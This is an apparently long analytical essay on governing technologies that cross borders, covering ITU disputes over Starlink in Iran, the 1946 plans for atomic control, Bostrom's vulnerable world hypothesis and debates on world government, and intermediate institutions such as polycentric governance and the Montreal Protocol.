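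The Board then acknowledged that a government's failure to follow Resolution 22 did not give it the authority to suspend a network's frequencies. It repeated its requests and decided to report the problem to the next world radio conference. At its meeting in June and July it said much the same, and neither Norway nor the United States had responded to Iran's latest submission, according to Tehran Times' *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink*. In October Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador and delivered a formal protest, as Tehran Times' *Iran protests Norway’s inaction over unauthorized Starlink operations* reports.

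The Board has more power in some cases. At the same summer meeting, it ordered the deletion of all frequencies registered for a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, because China had not answered requests to show that the network was still operating. The Board can remove an entry that appears to be unused, but not one that its owner is using in breach of the rules. Even if Starlink's entries were deleted, its satellites could keep operating. They would mainly lose their recognised protection against interference, and coordination would get worse for other networks too.

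The ITU has also protected Iran in less visible ways. After the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February, ITU staff treated every foreign application for frequencies that might affect Iran as if Iran had objected to it. This meant that Iran did not lose its place in the register by failing to answer letters during the war.

### The shutdown of January 2026

At the end of December 2025, protests over prices and the collapsing currency spread across Iran. In early January, without waiting for the ITU, the authorities cut off mobile and fixed internet nationwide but kept limited access to a domestic network. Security forces responded to the protests with lethal force and mass arrests.

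Tirone reports an estimate that people had smuggled about 50,000 Starlink terminals into Iran, roughly one for every 1,800 inhabitants, though many people can share one. According to van der Geest, the terminals became one of the few ways to get news and evidence of the killings out of the country. The authorities seized equipment and threatened users with up to ten years in prison. They also jammed the radio link and broadcast false GPS signals, which make a terminal miscalculate its position.

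Van der Geest puts the resulting loss at about 30 to 80 per cent of data packets, the small pieces in which data travel. Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, secretary of Iran's Supreme Council of Cyberspace, claims that about 80 per cent of Starlink's packets in the country were disrupted and that most of the rest became largely useless. He has a reason to exaggerate, since people are less likely to risk prison for a terminal they believe does not work.

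Even 80 per cent packet loss does not stop all communication. If a share *p* of packets is lost at random, each packet needs 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average, which is about 1.4 attempts at 30 per cent and five at 80 per cent. At either level, a text message would still get through slowly, but a video call would fail because resent packets would arrive too late. Actual losses come in bursts and can break a connection altogether, so real connections perform worse than this estimate.

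The shutdown supports Goldsmith's point about raising costs. Iran had no power over SpaceX, but by acting on people and equipment within its borders, it made satellite internet slow, dangerous and rare.

### Whose rights the rule protects

The rule that Iran relies on is useful because licensing lets governments keep frequencies clear for aircraft and emergency services, and apply consumer protection or privacy laws to foreign companies. A government may also have good reason to refuse an operator that answers to an enemy. Iran says that the United States and Israel used Starlink in operations against it, and a country at war with both can hardly ignore this. Rennó Nunes and Teixeira also list Sudan, Namibia, South Africa and Cuba as places where Starlink operated without authorisation, so Iran's complaint is not unique.

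But Iran also has duties to the people it cut off. It has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that protects the right to seek, receive and impart information regardless of frontiers. Governments may restrict this right by law when necessary for purposes such as national security, but a nationwide shutdown while security forces are killing protesters is very hard to defend as necessary. Iran also has not always respected the radio rules it now invokes. In 2010 the same Board urged it to stop interfering with European satellites, which carried channels including BBC Persian television.

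The Board cannot weigh any of this because, as van der Geest points out, the Radio Regulations contain no test of necessity or proportionality. A government can therefore present jamming witnesses' signals as ordinary frequency management. The Board may well be right that the terminals were illegal, but if Norway and the United States had done as it asked, the people sending out evidence in January would have lost their connection.

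One remedy would be an exception allowing satellite operators to keep serving a country whose government had cut every other link. Governments would have to adopt it, and those that shut down the internet would have a say. For now, SpaceX and the American government, which has legal authority over the company, decide in practice who stays connected. SpaceX cut off service to fraudsters in Myanmar and Russian soldiers in Ukraine, and left many Iranians connected. Those decisions are easy to sympathise with, but nobody in the countries concerned could have appealed if SpaceX had decided otherwise.

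### Doha, and the radio conference of 2027

In November the ITU held its highest-level meeting, which takes place every four years, in Doha. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reports that 179 member states agreed on priorities that include standards for AI, stronger submarine cables and radio frequencies for exploring the moon. It does not mention unauthorised terminals among them. Heise online's *Satelliten-Boom* reports that members gave the ITU more money to work through its backlog of satellite applications but added little to its duties on the internet.

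Iran had one success there, a resolution it had proposed on wartime damage to civilian telecommunications. Press TV's *Iran hails ITU resolution on wartime damage to telecommunications infrastructure* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster, presents it as a step towards compensation. Earlier this year, Iran's Foreign Ministry warned that taking up certain disputes in the ITU would exceed the organisation's technical mandate. The United States has made the same objection to the Board's decisions on Starlink. Both governments evidently want the ITU to stick to technical matters when its decisions might go against them.

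The ITU's members also elected the Radio Regulations Board that will serve from 2027 to 2030, and Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) lists an American, Jennifer Warren, among the twelve. The rule can change only at the world radio conference, which opens in Shanghai on 18 October 2027 and has an agenda item on unauthorised terminals for low-orbit satellites. SatNews' *United States Finalizes 20 Agenda Item Positions Ahead of WRC-27 Spectrum Negotiations* (2026) shows that the American government has settled much of its position nearly a year before the conference.

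Rennó Nunes and Teixeira describe proposals under discussion that would require operators to track each terminal, run control centres that can switch terminals off in real time, and keep their signals out of countries that have not authorised them. The countries where the big operators are based object that this is impractical and would hold back innovation. Rennó Nunes and Teixeira worry instead that smaller operators that already obey the rules might find the new requirements hardest to afford. Starlink, whose conduct prompted the proposals, could meet the requirements easily.

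An explicit rule would remove Norway's main legal argument, and Norway might then comply. But the rule would not give the Board a way to compel the United States.

### Where territorial control persists

Governments still have some control over communications despite satellites. A state controls the cables that carry nearly all its international traffic, and it can punish people for owning a satellite terminal. The United States can also regulate or sanction SpaceX. Countries have the least control when the satellite operator is foreign, keeps no staff or assets on their territory, and has a home government that does not want to help them.

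Much of the control that Iran has lost has therefore passed to another state. Other governments, including friendly ones, have drawn the same lesson. The European Union is planning its own satellite network, IRIS², and China is already launching several.

The host country's police may soon find it harder to control satellite communications, because satellites can now connect directly to ordinary phones, which are harder to ban than terminals. Space Intel Report reported in June that the Ukrainian operator Kyivstar had six million users of such a service from Starlink. The service runs on Kyivstar's own frequencies, so it still depends on a company with a Ukrainian licence. SpaceX agreed in 2025 to buy its own satellite frequencies, which could eventually let it reach phones without a local partner.

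## World government as an answer: atomic weapons in 1946 and catastrophic risk today

The ITU coordinates the world's radio traffic but owns no transmitters. In June 1946 the American government proposed a far stronger body, a world authority that would control every uranium mine and run every plant able to make the explosive for an atomic bomb. This proposal is the closest anyone has come to removing a technology with planetary effects from the control of territorial states.

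The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, but its leaders did not expect this to last. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against the bomb and that no single country could keep a monopoly on it. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission to look for ways to control the technology.

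### A world owner for uranium

Dean Acheson, deputy to the American secretary of state, led a committee that prepared a proposal for the commission and gave most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that built dams and sold electricity. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

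The consultants first considered how inspectors could enforce a ban on atomic weapons, but decided against relying mainly on inspection. Making fuel for a power station involves mostly the same steps as making explosive for a bomb, so inspectors at a national plant would have to detect its owner's intentions. By one estimate, a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors to check the staff as well as the instruments. Able scientists would not want the job, and less able ones would fall behind the people they were watching. Each government would also suspect its rivals of cheating, and so have a reason to cheat itself.

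The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority do all the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the refineries, separation plants and plutonium reactors, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still operate small research reactors and, later, power stations, using fuel leased from the Authority in a form unsuitable for bombs. Any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal whatever its owner intended, so inspectors would only have to find it.

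The Authority would not have been a world state, because it would have had no army. The consultants expected it to have at most a token guard, and relied instead on spreading its plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others could seize theirs and be at no disadvantage. In the last resort, safety would still have depended on states deterring one another, with the Authority ensuring that they had early and unmistakable warning.

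### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American proposal. According to the Department of Energy's official history, *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change was on enforcement. The consultants had deliberately left the subject out so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. In his speech to the commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators.

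Baruch wanted to end the Security Council veto on atomic energy because there might be little time to respond to a violation. Once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that the speech ended in warm approval, but that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

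Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when an adequate system of control was working. Acheson's covering letter to the original plan had already left Washington free to decide how long to keep making bombs, though some accounts treat Baruch's condition as another hardening of that plan. According to Rydell's 2006 article *Going for Baruch*, both versions had the United States keep its bombs until controls were in place, but Baruch was more explicit about the stages.

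In the meantime, Baruch offered to have the United States share enough information at the start for others to understand the plan, and hand over control of its facilities step by step. Acheson's committee estimated that the opening disclosures might save a capable country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme.

### Each side asks the other to go first

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before considering controls. Each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay.

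Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its bomb programme and let an international body run its uranium mines while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs in return for a promise, while American troops were leaving Europe and the Soviet army was still there. On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952.

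In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Campbell Craig, a scholar of international politics at Cardiff University, argues that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would consider giving up its atomic project without an ironclad guarantee that the other had permanently done the same. America's top military commanders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that even a "99% guarantee" was not good enough. Washington had recently learned of Soviet atomic spies, and Craig thinks Truman's advisers had lost faith in the scheme before Baruch presented it. He reads Baruch's terms as an offer that Stalin was certain to refuse, which let the United States blame Moscow for the failure. Craig concludes that only a world government could have given a complete guarantee, because inspectors who answered to rival governments never could.

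A 99 per cent guarantee would be worth even less today, because more countries have the bomb. If each of nine nuclear states had an independent 99 per cent chance of disarming honestly, the chance that all of them did would be 0.99⁹, or about 91 per cent, leaving about a 9 per cent chance that at least one had kept a hidden weapon.

Soviet records complicate Craig's lesson. The historian David Holloway examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 a Soviet physicist, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that his country's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies under the Security Council, where he would have kept his veto. Holloway does not take this as a sign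 that a deal was near. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

If so, better guarantees would not have changed Stalin's answer. The Soviet refusal is then weak evidence about how strong a world authority has to be, and Craig's lesson rests mainly on the American side of the case.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) also finds too many causes to isolate one, and calls the failure "overdetermined". The American and Soviet governments had different expectations and conflicting interests around the world, and their trust in each other had been declining since early 1945. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a recent study by Boudreaux and colleagues that stresses Soviet fear of lasting American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe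 still find it significant that influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's atomic monopoly, although some supporters were cynical and the support soon faded.

Rydell describes how, from the 1950s, governments let each country run its own nuclear industry under international inspection, the arrangement that the 1946 consultants had thought hopeless. He proposes banning the production of weapon-usable uranium and plutonium everywhere, without putting the plants under international ownership. As in the consultants' plan, inspectors would only have to detect a banned activity.

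### A world state, or a union without one

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the American theorist Alexander Wendt argues that the desire of people and nations to be recognised as equals will lead to a world state. Those who lack recognition fight for it, and as weapons improve, the fighting does everyone more harm. He expects this to push states through a series of stages, including collective security, in which all states defend each other, and finally to a world state. That state would be sovereign and able to act as one agent, and its subjects would accept its monopoly on force as rightful.

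Craig makes the narrower claim that a world state is necessary. It could be weak in other respects, but it would have to take every nuclear weapon from existing states and have enough power to stop anyone from building more. Otherwise, he argues, a nuclear power could defy it, leading to war or the collapse of the world state.

Deudney rejects this remedy and wants binding mutual restraints among states instead. Governments have killed enormous numbers of their own subjects, and the subjects of a murderous world state would have nowhere to flee. He also thinks a world government need not resemble a state, because it would have no foreign enemies to fight.

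Deudney proposes a nuclear union whose constitution would forbid anyone, including the union itself, to hold deployed nuclear weapons. Members could legally withdraw. Each would keep the means of rebuilding weapons at isolated, heavily defended sites of identical design, which the other members would monitor. More than one authority would have to approve any use, and courts could try heads of government in person for breaking the rules. He suggests that leaders might occasionally gather to watch a nuclear explosion from the shortest safe distance, to remember what the rules were for. He estimates that the material to be controlled, all the world's plutonium and weapon-usable uranium, would roughly fill a school gymnasium.

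Oppenheimer's 1946 plan was closer to this union than to a world state. Both use the threat of rearmament to discourage cheating, and neither gives a central body final authority backed by force.

Craig replies by asking who would run it, which he thinks is the question Stalin asked in 1946. An arms control body powerful enough to disarm everyone would need money, inspectors and the means to deal with violators, and in Craig's view only the United States could supply them. In a paper with John Ikenberry, Deudney has also called for the United States to promote liberal democracy worldwide. Russia and China would therefore see the union as American rule under another name and stay out. The members would then have to keep their own weapons, and the world would be much as it is now. The United States could try to force the others in by building an arsenal that cancelled out theirs, but Craig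 thinks this would carry a tremendous risk of nuclear war.

That reply has force, and the expiry of New START this February makes a gradual path through arms treaties look less likely than when he wrote. But the same objection applies even more strongly to Craig's own solution, because a government that would not trust an American-led inspectorate has more reason to refuse a world state that holds all the bombs. Craig answers that the great powers, out of shared fear, would have to compromise on who controlled it. He does not say what the compromise would be, and he leaves the problem of preventing tyranny to be solved afterwards.

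Deudney's union has a different weakness, which the American strategist Thomas Schelling described in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009). If several countries could rebuild their bombs within weeks, in any serious crisis each would fear that another had already started, and whoever finished first could threaten or attack the rest. Deudney can point out that leaders today may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. Weeks would leave time to check for errors and negotiate, though Schelling is right that governments might use that time to race to rebuild their weapons.

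### Bostrom's urn

Since the Cold War, researchers have extended the argument from nuclear weapons to global catastrophic risk, the risk of events that seriously damage human well-being worldwide. The most influential restatement is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they do not know how to un-invent things.

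Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made an atomic bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Before physicists worked out the details of nuclear fission, nobody could have been sure that making a bomb would be harder than that. The consultants of 1946 had noticed the same luck. They wrote that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy came from clay, iron or some other common material, and their plan could work only because it came from uranium.

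The danger of a black ball depends on what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which describes the present world. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global cooperation problems or restrain powerful states. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world has moved far enough out of this condition. Devastation here means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in economic output lasting over a decade.

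He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could do this:

| Bostrom's name | What goes wrong | His illustration | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | A lone person or small group can do enormous harm | Bombs made from metal and glass | Stopping individuals before they act |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Arsenals that nobody could protect from surprise attack | An authority or agreement that binds the great powers |
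| Worse global warming | Very many people gain from doing a little harm | A climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Enforceable limits that cover every country |
| Surprising strangelets | Someone causes the disaster by accident | An experiment that turns ordinary matter into a deadly exotic form | Caution that rivals also observe |

The accidental case is more plausible than its name suggests. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

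### Watching everyone, and governing everyone

Bostrom thinks that neither halting dangerous research nor changing people's motives would be enough. Stopping all technological progress would mean giving up a great deal and would be very hard to enforce, though governments could usefully slow some fields and speed up others that protect people. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would do little good if one person could do it alone. He therefore relies on extremely effective preventive policing to stop individuals and effective global governance to restrain states.

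The policing would have to be extreme. Suppose that one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, would use an easily made nuclear weapon, and that each tries once. If the police stop 99 per cent of attempts, about eight succeed. If they stop 99.9 per cent, there is still a 55 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. They would have to stop around 99.999 per cent to bring that chance below one in a hundred.

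Bostrom illustrates what this might take with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, it would be less than one per cent of world output. The scheme is a thought experiment and he acknowledges its dangers, but he suggests that governments might develop the ability to switch on such surveillance quickly.

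Policing also needs global governance, because a single country that failed to watch its people would expose all the others. Smallpox eradication had the same weakest-link problem, but with much more time to fix the weak link. Bostrom claims that nobody should feel sure his hypothesis is false, though he does not claim it is true. He says the benefits of policing and governance would have to be weighed against their drawbacks.

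Bostrom's earlier essay *What is a Singleton?* (2006) describes a broader idea than a world state. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a worldwide dictatorship, or a machine powerful enough to rule. Bostrom thinks a singleton could end arms races and wars, but he adds that it could be good or bad.

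The philosopher Toby Ord is more reluctant. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, which he defines as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He blames much of this risk on the logic of public goods. The United States has about a twentieth of the world's people, so a US government that counted only its own citizens would undervalue protection from extinction by a factor of about twenty.

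Even so, Ord does not want the world to become one country, since a single centre of power could make a tyranny or a moral mistake permanent, which he would count as an existential catastrophe. He guesses it would be better to adopt the fewest binding constraints that could stop people in one or two countries from endangering everybody. He imagines a kind of constitution for humanity, backed by money and enforcement.

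### Tyranny without an outside

The economist Bryan Caplan gives the most detailed case for fearing a world government in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He points out that totalitarian regimes have so far not lasted. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, new leaders lost interest in the old methods after the founders died, partly because they could see that freer countries were richer. A totalitarian world government would face no foreign armies and no richer neighbours. Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that one will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

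Wendt answers that a world despotism would be unstable even without outside enemies, because people it refused to recognise would keep struggling against it. Many empires have broken up from within, which gives his argument some support. But subjects have usually succeeded when soldiers and officials stopped obeying, and future governments might need fewer of them. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that artificial intelligence could enforce a set of rules indefinitely because, unlike human officials, it need not die or change its goals. If he is right, Wendt's argument is much weaker for a government with such technology than for past governments.

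MacAskill's point also weakens the case for leaving things as they are, because one country with a large enough lead in military technology could impose a permanent order on the rest without anyone agreeing to a world government. The danger of tyranny is therefore a reason to limit any authority, world or national. That makes Deudney's design attractive, since it leaves nobody holding the weapons a tyrant would want.

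The case for a world authority depends heavily on the period considered. Suppose the world faces a one in six risk of catastrophe every century without an authority. Suppose also that creating one carries a one in four risk of war or permanent tyranny, after which the risk falls to 2 per cent a century. The chance of avoiding disaster for one century is then 83 per cent without the authority and about 74 per cent with it. Over two centuries the chance is slightly higher with the authority, and over five it is 68 per cent with it and 40 per cent without. These numbers are invented, and Ord expects the present level of risk to be temporary, either because people will reduce it or because a catastrophe will destroy them. If they can reduce it without an authority, the case for accepting the one in four risk disappears.

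### Mistakes that no rival can correct

A world authority could also fail by choosing the wrong policy. In the 1430s the Ming court ended China's great ocean voyages, and no other Chinese ruler could continue them. After the king of Portugal rejected Christopher Columbus's plan, Columbus could take it to Spain. Where governments compete, people can compare policies and copy the better ones, but people under a single government may never learn that another policy would have worked better.

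This objection is strongest against a government with general powers. Craig's world state could leave schools, taxes and hospitals to its members and keep only the weapons, so countries could still experiment with everything else. Bostrom could add that countries cannot learn from one another's errors if the first error kills everybody. But an authority over dangerous inventions would have to decide which ones were dangerous, often before anyone had built them. It might forbid a vaccine technology for resembling a weapon, and people everywhere would lose the vaccine. Councils that require unanimity can wrongly block good measures, and a world authority that feared catastrophic inventions would have the same bias.

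### Who the dangerous people are

The surveillance in Bostrom's example has drawn the most hostility. It would reduce privacy and might not work. If software wrongly flagged only one person in a million each day, officers would have to examine about 8,000 innocent people while looking for a few hundred real plotters, who would know about the cameras. Those running the system would also hold more power over other people than any government in history.

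Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies at Cambridge, disputes the idea of the lone destroyer in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that a small number of powerful states, armies and companies create most of the risk of global catastrophe, and he wants ordinary citizens to have far more control over them. A surveillance state would give citizens less. Kemp is largely right about the record so far, since governments built all the nuclear weapons and no individual could have. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns later technology, however, and in two of his four cases the danger comes from powerful states (the safe first strike) or ordinary economic activity (the worse global warming). For those two cases he recommends global governance, which does not require surveillance of whole populations.

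Another response is to build better defences. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that inventors should concentrate on defences that no central authority has to run, such as cleaner indoor air, quick vaccine production and more secure software. Governments could adopt these without trusting one another. Cleaner air would help against many engineered viruses, whoever released them, but not against a bomb made from metal and glass. Buterin also discusses stronger international measures in case advanced artificial intelligence arrives before the defences are ready.

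### Getting there

Even people who would like to live under a good world government may fear the process of creating one. In 1946 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States and its allies to press the Soviet Union to join an international authority, even at the risk of war. Deudney recalls that the American writer James Burnham went further and proposed using the atomic monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union and then form a world government. Either policy might have caused the catastrophe that the authority was meant to prevent, and the danger would be much greater now that several states have nuclear weapons.

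A voluntary transition has risks too. As countries disarmed, a hidden warhead would become more valuable, so the temptation to cheat would be greatest in the last stage. The consultants of 1946 and Deudney both propose moving in stages and letting countries rearm if the scheme collapses. This makes the transition safer, but it also means that the final authority cannot give the complete guarantee that Craig says governments will demand.

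A nuclear war might frighten governments into uniting, but Craig thinks this would come too late, because the survivors might not see the case for world government until the war had destroyed most of what there was to govern.

### Is there a black ball?

The hypothesis is that a devastating invention will come if technology continues to develop, and there is little direct evidence for it. People have made a great many inventions without drawing a black ball. One reply is that nobody would be alive to record a fatal draw, so survivors should not take comfort from their own survival. This reply works for extinction but much less well for Bostrom's definition of devastation, under which 85 per cent of people might survive. The good record is therefore some evidence against the hypothesis, although it comes mostly from periods when nobody could manipulate atoms or genes.

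The urn is also misleading in one respect, because people do not draw inventions blindly. Scientists often have an idea what their research will produce, and they can invent the defence first or decide to stop. Several biologists, for example, recently gave up their work on mirror bacteria without a world government forcing them to.

Supporters of Bostrom's view can draw a different lesson from the same case. The alarm came only after years of work towards mirror cells, and the restraint depends on a small community of specialists whose work is slow and expensive. If making a mirror cell came to cost a few thousand dollars, the number of people able to do it might grow from dozens to millions, and voluntary restraint would no longer be enough.

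How much government such a danger would require depends largely on whether every way of making the weapon needs something rare, as atomic bombs need uranium. A complete mirror genome, which the biologists' warning singled out for control, may be such a requirement, and states could control it with a narrow treaty and some inspectors. If a weapon could be made from clay, no narrow treaty would be enough, and states would have to choose between the camera surveillance Bostrom describes and hoping that nobody uses the weapon.

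## Institutions between the nation state and a world state

A narrow treaty with inspectors gives an international body power over one activity and leaves the rest to states. Several writers have built general theories on this idea, because they think governments need not choose between sovereign nations and a world state. They disagree about who should hold the shared powers and how much force those powers require.

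### Agencies organised by task

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who worked in Britain, published *A Working Peace System* in 1943. He thought that plans for a world federation required nations to settle who was sovereign before they had done anything useful together. He preferred to start with specific tasks and give each agency the powers and area its task needed. Railways might need a continental authority, shipping an intercontinental one and aviation a worldwide one. Rosenboim (2013) describes how Mitrany, who also advised the company Unilever, took cooperation between private businesses as his model and hoped to "make frontiers meaningless". He admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, whose dams served several American states and whose chairman led the consultants of 1946.

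Specialists would run each agency. Canadian diplomats extended the idea to membership and influence, which would go to the countries with a special interest in a subject and the most to contribute, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Functionalism*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still works partly like this, since it reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Mitrany's agencies would have no army and would enforce their rules by refusing service to a government that abused it. States would keep every power they had not handed over, and Mitrany expected them to hand over more as the agencies proved useful.

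The appreciation *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998) credits Mitrany with influencing the United Nations' specialised agencies, such as the WHO. But *International functionalism and democracy* (Theiler, 2022) notes that these agencies did not become what functionalists had advocated, which is one reason interest in their theory declined. Shared membership has not kept countries at peace either. Russia and Ukraine both belonged to the WHO and the Universal Postal Union when Russia invaded in 2022. Both organisations continued their work, so the evidence counts more against Mitrany's hope that such agencies would bring peace than against organising international cooperation by task.

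### Many centres of decision

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, doubted that people need an authority above them to solve a shared problem. She studied polycentric governance, in which many overlapping centres make decisions at different scales and none has authority over all the others. *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom, 2010) applies the idea to climate change.

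Ostrom's evidence began with American cities, where she and her colleagues compared police departments serving similar neighbourhoods. They never found a large department that gave citizens better direct services than the smaller ones nearby, although reformers in the 1950s had thought that a metropolitan area with dozens of separate governments must be chaotic. Research on fisheries, forests and irrigation showed that many small and medium-sized groups restrain themselves without outside orders. They do so when members know who else is involved and trust that most others are complying.

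Under this approach, a city, company or state makes rules for its own domain and enforces them by using its own powers and monitoring the others. National governments keep all their authority. By 2010 the mayors of 1,026 American cities had promised to cut emissions to at least 5 per cent below their 1990 level, and ten north-eastern states were auctioning permits to emit carbon dioxide from power stations. These efforts have local benefits, such as lower fuel bills and cleaner air, so the people who pay for them can benefit before the rest of the world acts.

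Ostrom quotes a 1961 definition of a polycentric system in which members can turn to central mechanisms to resolve conflicts. American suburbs in a dispute could go to a state court, but countries often have no comparable authority to turn to. She accepted that the atmosphere is far larger than any commons she had studied and that a treaty was still needed. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than a tenth higher than when she wrote, so local efforts have at best slowed the rise.

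*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011) describes something similar among states. It uses "regime complex" for a loosely linked set of separate agreements on one subject. In a lecture with the same title, Keohane (2010) listed some of the parts, including the UN climate treaties, World Bank funds and bilateral deals such as one between Norway and Indonesia. The members of each agreement decide its terms, and their main sanction is to withhold its benefits. Norway promised Indonesia up to a billion dollars for protecting its forests but paid only for results, and Indonesia ended the deal in 2021 because it thought the money was coming too slowly.

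States keep nearly all their powers under this arrangement, including the right to leave. Keohane and Victor do not assume that a loose arrangement is a good one. In the discussion-paper version, they set six standards for it, among them accountability, "determinacy" (rules clear enough to show who has broken them) and "epistemic quality" (agreement with the science). They argued only that it has advantages over any comprehensive treaty that governments would accept, and they saw little reason to expect it to hold warming to two degrees. The Paris Agreement of 2015 moved in this direction. After years of failing to impose commitments from the top, negotiators turned to commitments that each government chose for itself (Sabel and Victor 2016, *Making the Paris Process More Effective*).

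### Binding powers at the smallest workable scale

Jonathan Blake and Nils Gilman of the Berggruen Institute think voluntary arrangements are inadequate. Their book *Children of a Modest Star* (2024) relies on subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest unit able to handle a problem should have the power to do so. For a bus route this is a city, and for the atmosphere it is the whole planet. Their earlier essay *Governing In The Planetary Age* would leave national governments to oversee military matters and distribute economic goods, while moving many of their other powers to larger or smaller units. Blake and Gilman reject a single world state and propose planetary bodies that would each have authority over one subject.

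In *The Third Great Decentering*, Gardels quotes the book on how this would work for the climate. A Planetary Atmospheric Steward would set binding limits on greenhouse gases, national governments would handle the economic and political consequences, and local governments would settle the details. A second agency would watch farms, forests and the wildlife trade for new diseases, and could order governments to carry out their pandemic plans.

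Blake and Gilman do not say what would happen if the Steward set a limit for India and India's parliament refused it. Their book ends with a list of open questions, including one a friend kept asking them, "Where are the guns?" Sabine Selchow, a reviewer in *Roundtable XXVI-24* (Sluga, Dalby and colleagues, 2025), prefers to wait until someone answers them. Gardels is sympathetic but thinks people will obey such bodies only if they share a view of the world, and climate and pandemics are among the subjects they disagree about most bitterly.

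Subsidiarity also leaves open who decides whether a smaller unit can cope. In their reply to the reviewers, Blake and Gilman say that a local body's failure would justify moving its authority to a larger one. If the larger body decides whether the local one has failed, it can expand its own powers. Subsidiarity has been in the European Union's treaties since the 1990s, and the EU's judges have been very reluctant to strike down a law for breaching it.

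### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard gases in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They are stable near the ground, but strong sunlight in the stratosphere breaks them apart and frees chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring.

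Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* points out that such arrangements rarely emerge fully formed. In 1990 the protocol's members agreed to end CFC use altogether, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

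An unusual voting rule helped the members move quickly. Once a gas is on the list, a two-thirds majority that includes most of the richer members and most of the poorer ones can speed up the cuts for everybody without new ratifications. The members have reached consensus each time, but each government has accepted in advance that others could outvote it. This gives the members together an authority close to the one Mitrany wanted for his agencies.

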